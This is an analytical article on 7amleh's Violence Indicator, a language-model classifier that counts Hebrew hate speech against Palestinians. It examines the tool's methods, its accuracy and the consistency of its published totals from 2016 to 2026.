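# 7amleh's Violence Indicator: an AI tool that counts Hebrew hate speech against Palestinians

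## What the Violence Indicator is and where it came from

The Violence Indicator is an automated system that tracks hateful and violent posts in Hebrew about Palestinians. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, announced it in October 2023, in the second week of the war in Gaza. The system collects Hebrew posts and comments from social platforms, mainly X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook. A language model classifies each text by whether it is hateful or violent, and a public website, 7or, displays the running totals.

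7amleh, pronounced "Hamleh", is the working name of the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media. The 7 stands for an Arabic letter, a heavy h. The organization is based in Haifa, according to +972 Magazine's *Hate speech against Palestinians posted every 71 seconds*. It was founded in 2013 and works across Jerusalem, Gaza, the West Bank and Israel, according to a fundraising profile, GlobalGiving's *7amleh- Arab Center for Social Media Advancement*. Nadim Nashif, a co-founder, directs it. His biography in Al-Shabaka's *The Rise in Hate Speech Targeting Palestinians in Israeli Social Media* also lists two decades of youth and community work and time coordinating the youth wing of Balad, an Arab party in Israel.

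7amleh researches digital rights, trains Palestinians in digital security and lobbies governments and companies. Its *About Us* discloses, as Israeli law requires, that most of its money comes from "foreign governmental entities". 7amleh also uses its counts of hateful posts in its campaigns, which is a good reason to look at how each number was produced.

### Flagged posts and submitted cases

7or is two years older than the Indicator. Its name means "free" in Arabic, according to TRT World's *New platform to monitor violations against Palestinian digital rights*. 7amleh opened the site on 1 November 2021 with a grant from the European Endowment for Democracy (7amleh, 2021). Users could report violations of their digital rights, including removed content, hacking, smear campaigns, fake news, incitement and hate speech. A second tool let researchers and journalists draw figures from the database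 of reports.

According to 7amleh's *We monitor, document, follow up*, when a user submits a report to 7or, staff check it, ask the user for any missing information and escalate it to the social media company concerned. They then add the case to the site's graphs and later tell the user the outcome. A report handled this way is a submitted case, whereas a flagged post is a text that the Indicator's model has classified as hateful or violent, normally without anyone at 7amleh reading it.

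The first announcement of the Indicator, on 19 October 2023, uses the word "documented" for both kinds of number, which helps explain why readers mixed them up. 7amleh (2023) reported over 103,000 instances of hate speech or incitement among 120,000 Hebrew posts collected between 7 and 18 October, and an additional 701 violations over the same days. The 103,000 are flagged posts, while the 701 are submitted cases that staff reviewed and passed on to the companies.

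Of the 701 cases, 415 concerned hate speech and incitement. The other 286 concerned nearly the opposite complaint, that platforms had taken down too much by restricting or removing Palestinian activists' accounts, so the 701 cases are not a hand-checked sample of the larger number. The accounts 7amleh listed included the Arabic Facebook page of Quds News Network, a Palestinian outlet with more than 8 million followers on the platform, which Meta had permanently removed. 7amleh found the vast majority of its flagged posts on X, while most of the silencing it recorded took place on Meta's Facebook and Instagram.

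In those twelve days, the model flagged about 250 posts for every hate-speech case that a user submitted. The ratio was higher for 2023 as a whole, for which 7amleh's *Racism and Incitement Index* (2024) reports more than 10 million flagged posts and 2,749 submitted cases of violent or hateful Hebrew content.

### How 7amleh counted before 2023

That index is an annual report that began well before the Indicator. 7amleh's *The Index of Racism and Incitement in Israeli Social Media 2018* (2019) reported an inciting post every 66 seconds, which is probably the index's most widely repeated figure. It is an average based on the 474,250 posts 7amleh counted for that year.

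The early totals came from keyword searches. Vigo, a Tel Aviv company that monitors social media, did the counting for the 2016 edition. According to +972 Magazine's *Israelis post anti-Arab racism online every 46 seconds, study finds*, Vigo's search algorithm started from 100 names and keywords and cross-checked them with racist words and phrases of incitement common on Israeli social media. So a post would count if it contained, say, the name of an Arab member of parliament and a slur. 7amleh (2018) described a list of 100 Hebrew keywords for the 2017 edition, made with Vigo and the Berl Katznelson Foundation, an Israeli organisation. APC, an international network to which 7amleh belongs, described a list of the same length for 2018.

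7amleh's *Index of Racism and Incitement 2019* (2020) and *Racism and Incitement Index 2020* (2021) also mention Vigo. The announcements of the next two editions, *Racism and Incitement Index 2021* (2022) and *Index of Racism and Incitement 2022* (2023), do not, but the description of the method hardly changed. For the 2022 edition, 7amleh still described monitoring "the intersection of racist and violent labels and words".

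| Year covered | Items counted | Share of items about Arabs or Palestinians | Found on Facebook | Found on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 675,000 | not given | not given | not given |
| 2017 | 445,000 | 1 in 9 | 82% | 7% |
| 2018 | 474,250 | 1 in 10 | 66% | 16% |
| 2019 | 495,000 | 1 in 11 | 41% | 30% |
| 2020 | 574,000 | 1 in 10 | 19% | 61% |
| 2021 | 620,000 | 11% (of "overall speech online") | 19% | 58% |
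| 2022 | 685,000 | not given | 20% | 51% |

The totals climb from 2017 on, but the share barely moves. In 2019 the share fell slightly while the count rose, because people wrote more posts about Arabs altogether (5.4 million, against 4.7 million the year before). In the same release, 7amleh put the 2018 count at 464,000, about 10,000 lower than it had first published. The share was higher during the fighting of May 2021. 7amleh's *Index of Racism and Incitement* (2021), a special edition on that fighting, found racism, insults or incitement in 183,000 of 1,090,000 conversations about Arabs and Palestinians between 6 and 21 May, or about one in six.

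By then, "conversations" had replaced "posts" as the usual unit. According to The Independent's *Violent speech against Palestinians escalated as Israel assaulted Gaza, new report claims*, the word in May 2021 covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, as well as blogs, forums and "talkbacks" (reader comments under news articles). Comments on web articles made up 26% of the 685,000 items for 2022. The Indicator monitors social media platforms, so its count does not include these comments.

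A keyword search wrongly counts posts that quote a slur in order to condemn it, and it misses insults that use none of the listed words. The choice of words also seems to matter a good deal. The Berl Katznelson Foundation publishes an annual Hate Report, also with Vigo, and its 2022 edition found 255,000 expressions of hate against Arabs, The Jerusalem Post reported. That is well under half of 7amleh's total for either 2021 or 2022. The periods and categories may not match exactly, but each organisation's choice of search terms probably explains part of a difference this large.

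Incitement can be a crime in Israel. According to +972 Magazine, 7amleh used the word "incitement" to draw attention to the hundreds of Palestinians arrested over posts while few Israeli Jews faced similar charges.

### Huwara

In late February 2023, after a shooting by a Palestinian gunman, a mob of Israeli settlers attacked Huwara, a Palestinian village in the West Bank. They destroyed homes and vehicles, and one Palestinian was shot dead. Three months later, 7amleh (2023) published an analysis of what Hebrew-speaking Twitter users had written about the village between January and the end of March. It collected 15,250 tweets with the hashtag "Huwara" or "Wipe out Huwara". Using a sentiment analysis algorithm, which estimates whether a text's tone is positive or negative, it found that 80.2% of the tweets contained negative content against the village and its residents.

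7amleh went further and said that this speech "contributed to" the attacks. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the hostility. From the day of the attack to the end of March, 7amleh counted an average of 188 negative tweets a day, from about 158 accounts. At that rate, roughly half of all the negative tweets date from the attack or afterwards, too late to have helped cause it. 7amleh also reported that incitement intensified on the eve of the attack, which fits its claim, though anger at the shooting could have driven both the tweets and the violence. The measure is also flawed, because a tweet can be negative without being incitement. A Hebrew tweet expressing horror at the settlers, for example, might well score as negative.

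Huwara became 7amleh's usual example of why online speech needs monitoring. In October 2023, Nashif called on X to act, warning that violent tweets could lead to attacks on Palestinians, as incitement on the platform had before.

### From keyword lists to a classifier

Nashif gave that warning on 12 October, a week before 7amleh first named the Indicator. 7amleh (2023) said it had by then detected more than 19,000 cases of hate speech and incitement in Hebrew on X. These came from a pool of 23,000 Hebrew tweets, according to a joint statement by civil society groups in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 48 CSOs urge tech companies to respect Palestinian digital rights* (2023). The 19 October announcement gave a figure of 103,000 posts and described the linguistic model as "recently developed". 7amleh later gave two different launch dates, October 2023 in a February 2024 account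 and November 2023 in a July 2024 one. October fits better, because 7amleh was already publishing the tool's results by 19 October.

The new part was the classifier, a model that assigns a text to a category, such as hateful or not hateful. Developers usually train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. It learns to assess the whole text, whereas a keyword search only looks for matching words.

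Judging the indicator's output requires three more terms. Accuracy is the share of all texts that a classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are actually hateful or violent. For a published count of flagged posts, precision matters more than accuracy because it measures how much of the count is correct. The base rate is the share of all collected posts that are actually hateful or violent, whether or not the classifier flags them.

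A classifier can have high accuracy but low precision when the base rate is low. *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT*, which Nashif co-wrote with Hamad, Jarrar and others, describes a set of 15,881 Hebrew tweets gathered by searching for 55 keywords, including the Hebrew for "terrorist", "Gaza" and "slaughter". Bilingual Palestinian graduate students labelled the tweets by hand and found 1,200 offensive, a base rate of 7.6%. A classifier that flagged all 1,200, but also a tenth of the 14,681 harmless tweets, would label 91% of the tweets correctly. However, 1,468 of its 2,668 flags would be wrong, so its precision would be 45%.

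The tweets in that study date from December 2020 and January 2021, so Nashif was involved in classifier research well before the war. In December 2023, Hamad and colleagues also presented a prototype dashboard of Hebrew posts from the Twitter accounts of 75 Israeli politicians. 7amleh did not mention this work when it announced the Indicator, which may or may not use the same model.

In its first results, the Indicator flagged 86% of the posts it had collected, far more than that 7.6% or the one in ten of the old index. The war will explain some of the difference, and the way 7amleh gathers posts probably explains much of the rest. *Racism and Incitement Index 2024* (Salahat and Qadi, 2025) describes the method for the 2024 edition, which searches X for hateful and violent keywords and hashtags. The collected posts therefore already contain a lot of hostile language before the classifier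 runs, whereas the old index measured hateful posts as a share of all posts about Arabs and Palestinians. The 86% is not the share of Hebrew posts on X that are hateful, or even the share of Hebrew posts about Palestinians that are.

### The Arabic version

7amleh (2024) launched an Arabic Violence Indicator on 15 July 2024. Its results also appear on 7or. The tool is meant to detect violent content and hate speech "among Palestinians", rather than to mirror the Hebrew tool by counting Arabic posts against Israelis or Jews. It is also meant to sort the results by gender, political background, religious background and other factors. Ahmad Qadi, 7amleh's monitoring and documentation manager, presented it as a way to combat violent content and online threats "within Palestinian society", and hoped it would help protect active users from attacks that carry over into offline life.

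Comparing the Hebrew and Arabic totals would therefore not show which population is more hostile to the other. For its first Arabic figures, 7amleh ran the model on posts dating back to January 2024 and reported around 261,000 violent items, 88.6% of them on Facebook, 6.4% on Telegram and 5% on X. Of all these items, 48.6% were violent or hateful on the basis of gender. In the first Hebrew results, political and racial hostility accounted for 97% of the flagged posts, and gender was one of several motives that made up the remaining 3%.

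## How the tool collects and classifies Hebrew posts

Most of what 7amleh has published about how the Indicator works is in the index for 2024, where Salahat and Qadi describe the methodology in about a page.

### Gathering posts

On X, 7amleh searches for hateful and violent keywords and hashtags, and the classifier must then pick out the harmless posts. On Facebook, 7amleh compiled a list of hundreds of pages and collected the posts and comments on them. The Facebook data for 2024 covered about twice as many users as the X data.

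The tool collects X posts by their wording and Facebook comments by the page they appear on. Comments under a news story will include jokes, condolences and quarrels between readers as well as abuse, so hate speech is probably a smaller share of the Facebook pool than of the X pool. A list of pages full of far-right politicians would also yield more hate than a list of local councils, and Salahat and Qadi describe their pages only as "various".

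Like the old keyword counts, the X search misses insults that aren't on its list, and the Facebook method misses whatever people write in groups or on their own profiles. How many posts the tool can collect from X also depends on the company's rules for data access, which have changed since the Indicator began.

### What counts as violent or hateful

Salahat and Qadi define two overlapping kinds of content, violent content and hate speech. Violent content creates "an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility, or violence". A post can do this by calling for violence, stating an intention to commit it, hoping for harm, or approving of, glorifying or identifying with violent acts. Violence means any action that harms people or damages property. Hate speech is any discriminatory or pejorative language, whether or not it calls for violence, that expresses or encourages hatred of people because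 of part of their identity, such as gender, race, nationality, religion or political opinion.

These definitions are broad. They cover approval of violence with no exception for military action, so a post welcoming an air strike on a Hamas commander seems to qualify. Because political opinion is on the list, a sneer at a party's voters could count as hate speech. A classifier that is given only the text of a post has little way to apply the much stricter-sounding test of "imminent risk", because the risk depends on who is writing, how many people are reading and what is happening nearby.

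Some of this breadth is justified. In one of the index's examples, the poster argues that "transfer", a euphemism for expelling Palestinians, is a legitimate solution and not a vulgar word. The post contains no slur or threat, so a narrow definition could easily miss it. In another example, the poster wishes death on all Gazans, which would count under almost any definition. A single total combines both posts with much milder insults.

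### From collected post to flagged post

7amleh's own classifiers determine whether a text contains hate speech and assign a motive. The motives for 2024 were political, racial, religious, gender-based and other. Large language models, which Salahat and Qadi compare to GPT models, then sort the content into finer categories. The 2025 results in *Hashtag Palestine 2025* (Qadi, 2026) include incitement, insults and smearing as categories, and have ethnic and geographic motives instead of a racial one.

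A classifier applies the standard set by the people who label its training examples. According to Qadi, 7amleh's own team labelled the training data, which he says makes the models better at interpreting language, context and political meaning. That seems plausible, since the team works on this material every day. But 7amleh also campaigns against the content it labels, and its staff may judge doubtful cases differently from other readers.

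In an early briefing on the war, 7amleh reported over 590,000 "model-classified cases" from the Indicator and, separately, 1,009 "verified violations" recorded through 7or.

Salahat and Qadi estimate that the system is 84% accurate, meaning it mislabels about one text in six. They do not say which texts they tested it on, or whether the figure covers detecting hate, classifying its motive, or both.

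### What 84% accuracy means for a count

An example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time on hateful and harmless posts alike, and it classifies 1,000 posts. The first column below is for a pool in which 7.6% of posts are hateful, the base rate of the Hebrew tweets that Hamad, Nashif and others studied. The second is for a pool in which half are hateful.

| | Base rate of 7.6% | Base rate of 50% |
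|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts in the pool | 76 | 500 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 64 | 420 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 148 | 80 |
| All flagged posts | 212 | 500 |
| Precision | 30% | 84% |

In the first pool, the model wrongly flags 16% of the harmless posts, which are so numerous that these false flags outnumber the hateful posts. Its count of 212 is nearly three times the true number. In the second pool, the total is correct only because the 80 harmless posts the model wrongly flags offset the 80 hateful ones it misses. If more than half the posts were hateful, the same model would undercount them.

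The Indicator flagged 86% of the 120,000 posts that 7amleh collected in October 2023. The model in the example could flag at most 84% of a pool, even if every post were hateful, so the Indicator's real errors must follow a different pattern, at least in its first results.

Those first results allow a rough check of the Indicator's precision, the share of its flags that are right. If it labelled 84% of the 120,000 posts correctly, it made about 19,200 mistakes. Even if every mistake was a harmless post flagged as hateful, about 83,800 of the 103,000 flags would be right, a precision of 81%. That is fairly reassuring, but it assumes that the 84% holds for these posts. 7amleh published the estimate in March 2025, for a later edition, and may have tested the system on a quite different mix of posts.

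### The Birzeit corpus

The closest public account of a model like the Indicator's is a study that Nashif wrote with Hamad and two other researchers from Birzeit University in the West Bank. They posted it on 6 September 2023, a month before the war. The Indicator may not use the same model, but the study describes each step of building a Hebrew classifier, including the steps that went badly.

Hamad and colleagues began with 147 keywords they expected to find in offensive tweets, then removed inflected forms, which left 55. Some of the words are violent, such as "burn" and "killing". Others only indicate a topic, such as "settler", "rockets", "Muhammad" and "Nakba", the Arabic name for the mass displacement of Palestinians in 1948. The topical words help explain the low base rate.

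Three Palestinian students living in Haifa labelled about 5,300 tweets each. An expert who had trained them then reviewed the labels. They marked 631 tweets as hate, 454 as violence, 124 as abusive and 4 as pornographic, and gave some tweets more than one label. For each offensive tweet, they also recorded the target, the topic and the offending phrase.

Some of these decisions were close. One tweet told Ahmad Tibi, an Arab member of Israel's parliament, that he was an Arab nationalist who wanted the destruction of Israel as a Jewish state. The students labelled it as hate, but another reader might call it a harsh political accusation.

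Researchers usually test such judgements by having two people label the same texts independently and measuring how often they agree. Hamad and colleagues could not do this fully because the students were no longer available. Instead, an outside reviewer checked 3,355 tweets, 21% of the total, including all those labelled offensive. The reviewer changed 73 of the offensive labels, about 6%, which the researchers take as a sign of high agreement. An independent test would have been stronger evidence, since a reviewer who can see the existing label may leave a doubtful one alone. The researchers also do not say how many of the 2,041 harmless labels the reviewer changed, so it is hard to tell how many offensive tweets the students missed.

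They then used the tweets to fine-tune two existing models, HeBERT and AlephBERT, which means training them further for a specific task. Both are Hebrew versions of BERT, a Google language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The researchers added a final layer that converts those numbers into a yes or no. HeBERT was originally trained on Hebrew web pages and Wikipedia, while AlephBERT's training data also included more than 71 million sentences from Twitter.

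Harmless tweets outnumbered offensive ones by twelve to one, so the researchers kept only 1,300 harmless tweets alongside the 1,200 offensive ones. They trained the models on 1,750 of these 2,500 tweets, used 250 to monitor the training and kept 500 for testing. For comparison, they used an earlier dataset of 2,026 Facebook comments that an Israeli team had labelled. The last column below gives the approximate score for always guessing the larger class.

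| Trained on | Tested on | HeBERT | AlephBERT | Always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birzeit tweets | Birzeit tweets | 63% | 68% | 52% |
| Birzeit tweets | Facebook comments | 64% | 69% | 59% |
| Facebook comments | Birzeit tweets | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| Facebook comments | Facebook comments | 79% | 86% | 59% |

The best result on the Birzeit tweets was 68%, 16 points better than guessing, on a test set in which nearly half the tweets were offensive. In the corpus as a whole, 7.6% are offensive. At that rate, if a model were right 68% of the time on both offensive and inoffensive tweets, about 15% of the tweets it flagged would be offensive.

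Hamad and colleagues argue that their Birzeit data may generalise better than the Facebook comments, because AlephBERT scored 69% when trained on their tweets and tested on the comments, but only 57% the other way round. However, guessing is easier on the comments, which accounts for more than half of the gap. HeBERT showed the opposite pattern, beating guessing by about 5 points on the comments and by 8 on the tweets. The evidence that the Birzeit data generalises better is therefore weak.

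Mixing the two datasets raised HeBERT's score on the Facebook comments by 2 points but made AlephBERT worse on both test sets. Hamad and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the two teams labelled by different standards, since one community may find something offensive that another does not. 7amleh's 84% presumably measures how often the system agrees with 7amleh's own labellers, so a group of Israeli labellers might well produce a different figure for the same model.

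### Newer Hebrew classifiers

Later studies report much higher accuracy. In *The Enemy from Within*, Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan (2025) trained models to find sentences that attack the legitimacy of political opponents, for example by calling them traitors. This task is similar to detecting hate speech, but narrower. They used 10,410 Hebrew sentences from parliamentary speeches, politicians' Facebook posts and news sites, and 17.4% of the sentences contained such an attack. Three people independently labelled a sample of 170 sentences, with substantial agreement.

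Their best model, the Hebrew language model DictaLM 2.0, was 90.5% accurate. Its precision was only 75.6%, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong, and it found 71.4% of the hostile sentences. A program that never flagged anything would have been about 83% accurate on this material. AlephBERT was 88.7% accurate, compared with 68% on the Birzeit tweets, but it beat guessing by only 6 points on this material and by 16 on the tweets. Accuracy figures from different datasets, including 7amleh's 84%, are therefore not comparable.

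That figure is at least believable. *Hebrew Offensive Language Detection with Reasoning*, a 2025 master's thesis by Krancenblum, reports a model with 85% accuracy and 85% precision on a standard set of Hebrew comments. OpenAI's GPT-5, with no special training, scored 0.77 on a combined measure of precision and recall (the share of offensive texts that a model finds), while the fine-tuned Hebrew models scored about 0.85. More recent general models may have closed that gap.

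Indirect hostility is harder to detect. Vanetik, Liberov and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Hebrew Communication*, prompted a large language model to sort comments from an Israeli news forum into explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive and harmless. They found that the model often labelled figurative or emotional comments as implicitly offensive even when the writer targeted nobody and intended no harm, so they dropped the implicit category and kept only explicit cases. 7amleh cannot easily do the same, because its definitions include hoping for harm and approving of violence, which people often express indirectly. People also write many more emotional posts in wartime, which gives a model more to misread.

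### What 7amleh has not published

The *Hebrew Corpus* page of SinaLab, the Birzeit research group, links to the labelled tweets, and the researchers have also released their keywords and fine-tuned models. Outsiders can therefore rerun the tests or dispute a label. 7amleh has published much less about the Indicator. On the home page of 7or, it explains step by step how staff handle a submitted case, but it gives no such explanation of the automated counts on the same site. Neither that page nor the two annual reports include the general keyword list, the list of Facebook pages, a test set or a precision figure.

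The 2024 index does give search terms or sample phrases for two special topics. One is gloating over rockets that hit Palestinian towns in Israel, with examples including "finally", "how fun" and "they deserve it". Most of these phrases are harmless by themselves, so 7amleh must have used further context to identify the 9,289 posts it counted as gloating, but Salahat and Qadi do not explain what it was.

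They also don't describe any step that checks whether a post is about Palestinians. 7amleh introduced the Indicator as a monitor of Hebrew hate "targeting Palestinians", but the classifiers only label whether a text is hateful and what motivates it. The index breaks down some content by the religion attacked but gives no method for this, and religion would not distinguish Palestinians from other Muslims or Christians.

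A lot of hostile Hebrew is about other Israelis. The Birzeit students found that most of their offensive tweets targeted Arabs and Palestinians, but their examples also include abuse of the journalist Ilana Dayan and an attack on a man as a leftist traitor. In the parliamentary speeches that Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan analysed, typical targets included Benjamin Netanyahu, Yair Lapid and "the Left". Comments under Israeli Facebook pages probably include many similar attacks. A model could correctly label such a comment as hateful and politically motivated, but the comment still wouldn't belong in a count of hate against Palestinians. In the first results, 63% of the flagged posts had a political or nationalist motive.

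The keywords on X may filter out much of this, but nobody outside 7amleh can check without the list. The other special topic, hate against Palestinian residents of Jerusalem, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its search terms include "residents of Jerusalem" and even "Jews from Jerusalem", and "idiot" and "scum" are among the most common words in the posts collected.

7amleh could settle most of this with fairly little work. Staff could read a random sample of 500 flagged posts to estimate the precision to within about four percentage points and to see how many of the posts are about Palestinians.

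## What the published counts show

7amleh publishes its totals of flagged posts in press releases and in two annual reports, the Racism and Incitement Index and *Hashtag Palestine*, a broader review of Palestinian digital rights. Early in the war, it published a new total about every two weeks. 7amleh (2023) announced on 14 November that the count had passed one million, and Qadaan later extended the count to the end of the year in *Hashtag Palestine 2023*. Each rate in the table is a total divided by the number of minutes in the period it covers.

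| Period | Flagged posts | Per minute | Platforms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2023 | about 7 million | 18 | 25% on Facebook | Salahat and Qadi |
| 7 to 18 October 2023 | over 103,000 (of 120,000 collected) | 6 | "vast majority" on X | 7amleh |
| 6 October to early November 2023 | over 590,000 | about 15 | majority on X | 7amleh |
| 7 October to 14 November 2023 | over 1 million | 18 | "vast majority" on X | 7amleh |
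| 7 October to 31 December 2023 | 2,935,000 | 23.7 | not given | Qadaan |
| All of 2023 | over 10 million | at least 19 | three platforms, about 75% on X | 7amleh |
| 2024 | 12,482,041 | 23.7 | 79% on X, 21% on Facebook | Salahat and Qadi |
| 2025 | 125,947 | 0.2 | 90% on X, 10% on Facebook | Qadi |

### The first weeks of the war

The rate for the first twelve days is by far the lowest of 2023. Qadaan's total implies that the tool flagged about 1.9 million posts between mid-November and the end of December, or roughly 28 a minute. Hebrew speakers may have grown angrier as the war went on, but they are unlikely to have posted nearly five times as much hate in December as in the days after the Hamas attack. More likely, 7amleh was still widening its collection in October, or later added posts it had missed.

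The breakdown by motive changed little between the first results and 14 November. The share of flagged posts with a political or nationalist motive rose from 63% to 68%, and the share with a racist motive fell from 34% to 29%. Qadaan gives the 68% and 29% figures for the 2,935,000 posts but cites the November press release, so they probably describe only the first million.

### Counting the months before the launch

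7amleh has also published a count for the first nine months of 2023, a period before the Indicator's launch. It must have collected the older posts afterwards and run the model on them, as it said it did for the first Arabic figures. Neither the press release on the 2023 index nor the 2024 index explains the procedure for the Hebrew posts.

A retrospective count misses posts that users or platforms have already deleted. A tweet from February 2023 could have been deleted in the eight months before the tool existed, while a tool running in real time can record a November tweet within minutes. The figure for the months before the war is therefore probably too low compared with the later ones. The keywords may also have lowered the earlier figure relative to the later ones, if 7amleh chose them with the vocabulary of the war in mind.

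Even so, the counts rose surprisingly little after 7 October 2023. According to Misbar's *Increased Hebrew Incitement Against Palestinians Aligns With Israeli Aggression on Gaza* (2024), the 2023 index averaged 19 posts a minute before that date and 23 afterwards, an increase of about a fifth. 7amleh called the increase in the latter part of the year "unprecedented". But under the old keyword method, the share of conversations about Arabs that were hateful rose from about one in ten to one in six during the much shorter fighting of May 2021. The Hamas attack and the war in Gaza seem very unlikely to have had a smaller effect. The Indicator's totals probably depend at least as much on how much 7amleh collects as on how much hate people post.

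Changes within a single year may be more informative, as long as the method stays the same. Misbar reports that the 2023 graph rose around the settlers' attack on Huwara and the Israeli assault on Jenin, as expected if the indicator works.

The totals from before the Indicator are not comparable with those it produced. 7amleh counted 685,000 items in all of 2022, while the new tool flagged about 780,000 in an average month between January and September 2023, before the war. No event in early 2023 could plausibly explain a jump of that size, so nearly all of it must come from the change of method.

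### What the 2024 total contains

*#Hashtag Palestine 2024* (Qa'adan, 2025) put the total for 2024 at 12,154,579. Two months later, Salahat and Qadi published the figure in the table, which is about 327,000 higher. 7amleh has not explained the difference, but it may have added late posts or run a revised model. The gap is under 3%, so it matters little overall, but it is a reason to doubt the last five or six digits.

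Salahat and Qadi attribute 8.7 million of the posts (70%) to political motives and 3.5 million (28%) to racial ones. Gender accounts for about 84,000 and "other" for 110,000. If each post has only one motive, that leaves about 43,500 for religion, or 0.3% of the total. Their conclusion still lists religion with politics and race among the primary drivers of incitement.

The political category is very broad. It covers hostility based on "opposition to or support for a political ideology, group, or figure", and Hamas is such a group. Misbar lists "Hamas" and "terrorists" among the most frequent terms in the 2023 posts. An angry post about Hamas could therefore be counted in the largest category with posts that call for the expulsion of all Palestinians, and the published figures do not separate the two.

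The count peaked in early June, mid-July and late August. Salahat and Qadi link all three peaks to political events but name the events only for June, the highest peak. Israelis were then arguing about an American proposal for a deal on Gaza and a UN Security Council resolution on a ceasefire. This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with their broader claim that online hate mirrors violence on the ground, because it attributes the year's highest peak to diplomacy.

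After X changed its data access rules on 28 January 2024, 7amleh had to adjust how it collected posts. In the index, Salahat and Qadi ask readers not to interpret any later fluctuation as a decrease in hate speech. Rising costs also led 7amleh to change its rate of collection from September, which they say may have hidden further peaks.

Users sent 7amleh 2,779 reports of violent content and related abuse in 2024, according to Qa'adan. The last quarter had the most, with 964, and the second had the fewest, with 510, even though it included the June peak. In late September and October, Israel escalated its war in Lebanon and Iran fired missiles at Israel. A monitor still collecting at its earlier rate would probably have registered something.

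A change in collection can distort an increase as well as hide a decrease or a peak. In its press release on Salahat and Qadi's index, 7amleh left out both warnings and announced "an alarming increase" in hate speech. The 2024 total is higher than the 2023 total, but most of 2023 came before the war. The rate in 2024 was 23.7 a minute, the same as in the last twelve weeks of 2023. This could be a coincidence, or it could mean that the tool was working near the limit of what 7amleh could afford to collect.

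### The fall in 2025

In 2025 the total fell by 99%. The Indicator flagged only slightly more posts in all of 2025 than in its first twelve days. That was fewer than a third as many as the old keyword search found in 2017, its lowest year.

Qadi introduces the 2025 data as "a huge number" of violent and harmful posts and does not mention that the previous year's count was a hundred times higher. 7amleh's summary of his report also gives the new total without the old one.

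A real collapse in hate speech is very unlikely. Two ceasefires in Gaza, one early in the year and one from October, may have reduced it somewhat, but cases of hate speech and related violations submitted to 7or rose slightly, from 2,779 to 2,910. Submissions are a rough guide because they depend on how many people know about 7or and use it, but they should still have fallen if hateful posts had dropped by 99%. Reporting from outside 7amleh does not fit a collapse either. A week before Israel's October 2026 election, Associated Press' *In their own words* (2026) reported that hate speech had surged under Benjamin Netanyahu's government, in office since the end of 2022.

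The most probable cause is therefore that 7amleh collected far fewer posts. X's rules cannot fully explain the drop, because the Facebook count fell even more steeply, from 2.6 million to 13,222. Meta began allowing more derogatory speech at the start of 2025, as Qadi notes, which should have raised the Facebook count if it had any effect. Costs could have lowered both counts, since 7amleh has to pay to gather posts and run its models on them.

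The average number of interactions per flagged post also rose, from about 15 in 2024 (187 million in total) to about 55 in 2025 (6.9 million in total). This may be because 7amleh now collects mainly from prominent accounts and pages and skips the mass of posts that hardly anyone sees. A smaller random sample of the same material should have left the average roughly unchanged. A change in how 7amleh counts interactions could also explain the rise.

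Qadi's breakdowns also use new categories. Ethnic hostility appears to be the largest basis for 2025, with 57,208 posts, followed by geographic and political hostility with about 28,000 each. If so, the political share fell from 70% to 22% in one year. Some of that drop may come from following different accounts, and some from the new geographic category, which could include posts about Gaza that the earlier model classified as political. The figures by basis add up to 119,953, about 6,000 less than the total.

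Incitement appears to make up about two-thirds of the 2025 posts (83,098) and hate speech just over a quarter (33,732). Most of the rest are insults. Qadi does not define these types, which matters because a call for violence is much more serious than an insult.

### X and Facebook

In 2024, 79% of the flagged posts were on X. Salahat and Qadi cite figures showing that only 37% of Israeli users are on X, compared with 87% on Facebook, and say this contrast "proves" that X does not moderate violent Hebrew content at all.

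The split between X and Facebook in 7amleh's counts depends partly on how widely 7amleh searches each platform, so it does not prove that one has more hate speech than the other. 7amleh searches X for hateful keywords but collects Facebook comments from a fixed list of pages. Adding another hundred pages would raise Facebook's total without any change on Facebook, and a longer list of keywords would do the same for X.

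Because the X posts also came from half as many users, X had about seven and a half times as many flagged posts per user. But the keyword search only picks up people who use hateful words, so X users would look more hateful even if the two populations were identical.

There is better evidence that X has a disproportionate amount of hateful Hebrew. The old keyword search covered both Facebook and X, then called Twitter. From 2020 to 2022, it found more than half of its items on Twitter and about a fifth on Facebook. According to Qa'adan, users submitted 2,779 cases in 2024, of which 1,834 concerned X and 527 concerned Facebook. The submissions have not always shown this pattern, though. In its early November 2023 briefing, 7amleh reported 598 submitted cases of hate speech, incitement and harassment, and 344 cases of hate speech or incitement were on Meta's platforms.

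None of these figures measures moderation directly, since people who want to argue about politics may simply prefer X. To compare how well the companies enforce their rules, 7amleh could collect similar hateful posts from each platform on the day they appear and check a week later how many are still online. Its tool is well suited to this because it collects posts in real time.

7amleh's *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content Against Palestinians During Genocide in Gaza* (2025) cites more than 2.5 million harmful Hebrew posts in 2024. This is almost certainly the Facebook part of the 12.5 million, so adding the two figures would probably count the same posts twice.

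### A share instead of a count

7amleh took a different approach in *Votes under Suspicion*, a study of the 2026 election campaign by Afnan Kanaaneh. It covers 30,808 Hebrew posts and their comments on Facebook, X and TikTok between 1 August and election day, 27 October. It found incitement or racism against Palestinian citizens of Israel in 6.7% of this content. People reviewed part of the sample.

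A share depends much less than a raw count on how many posts are collected. If 7amleh had collected half as many posts in the same way, the number of hateful ones would have halved, but the 6.7% would have stayed about the same. Shares for 2024 and 2025 would have shown whether hate speech had really fallen. The Indicator's first results included the number of posts collected, 120,000, but Salahat and Qadi and Qadi give no such number for the later totals.

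The election study's 6.7% and the 86% from October 2023 measure different things. In 2023, 7amleh looked for hate against Palestinians in general, in a pool that was probably full of hostile language to begin with. The election study looked for hate against one group, Palestinian citizens of Israel, in campaign material that was often about other matters. The share was presumably well above 6.7% among posts that discussed Arab citizens. 7amleh found hostile rhetoric in 43% of the Hebrew content about whether Arab parties should join the governing coalition, although "hostile rhetoric" may be a looser standard than incitement or racism.

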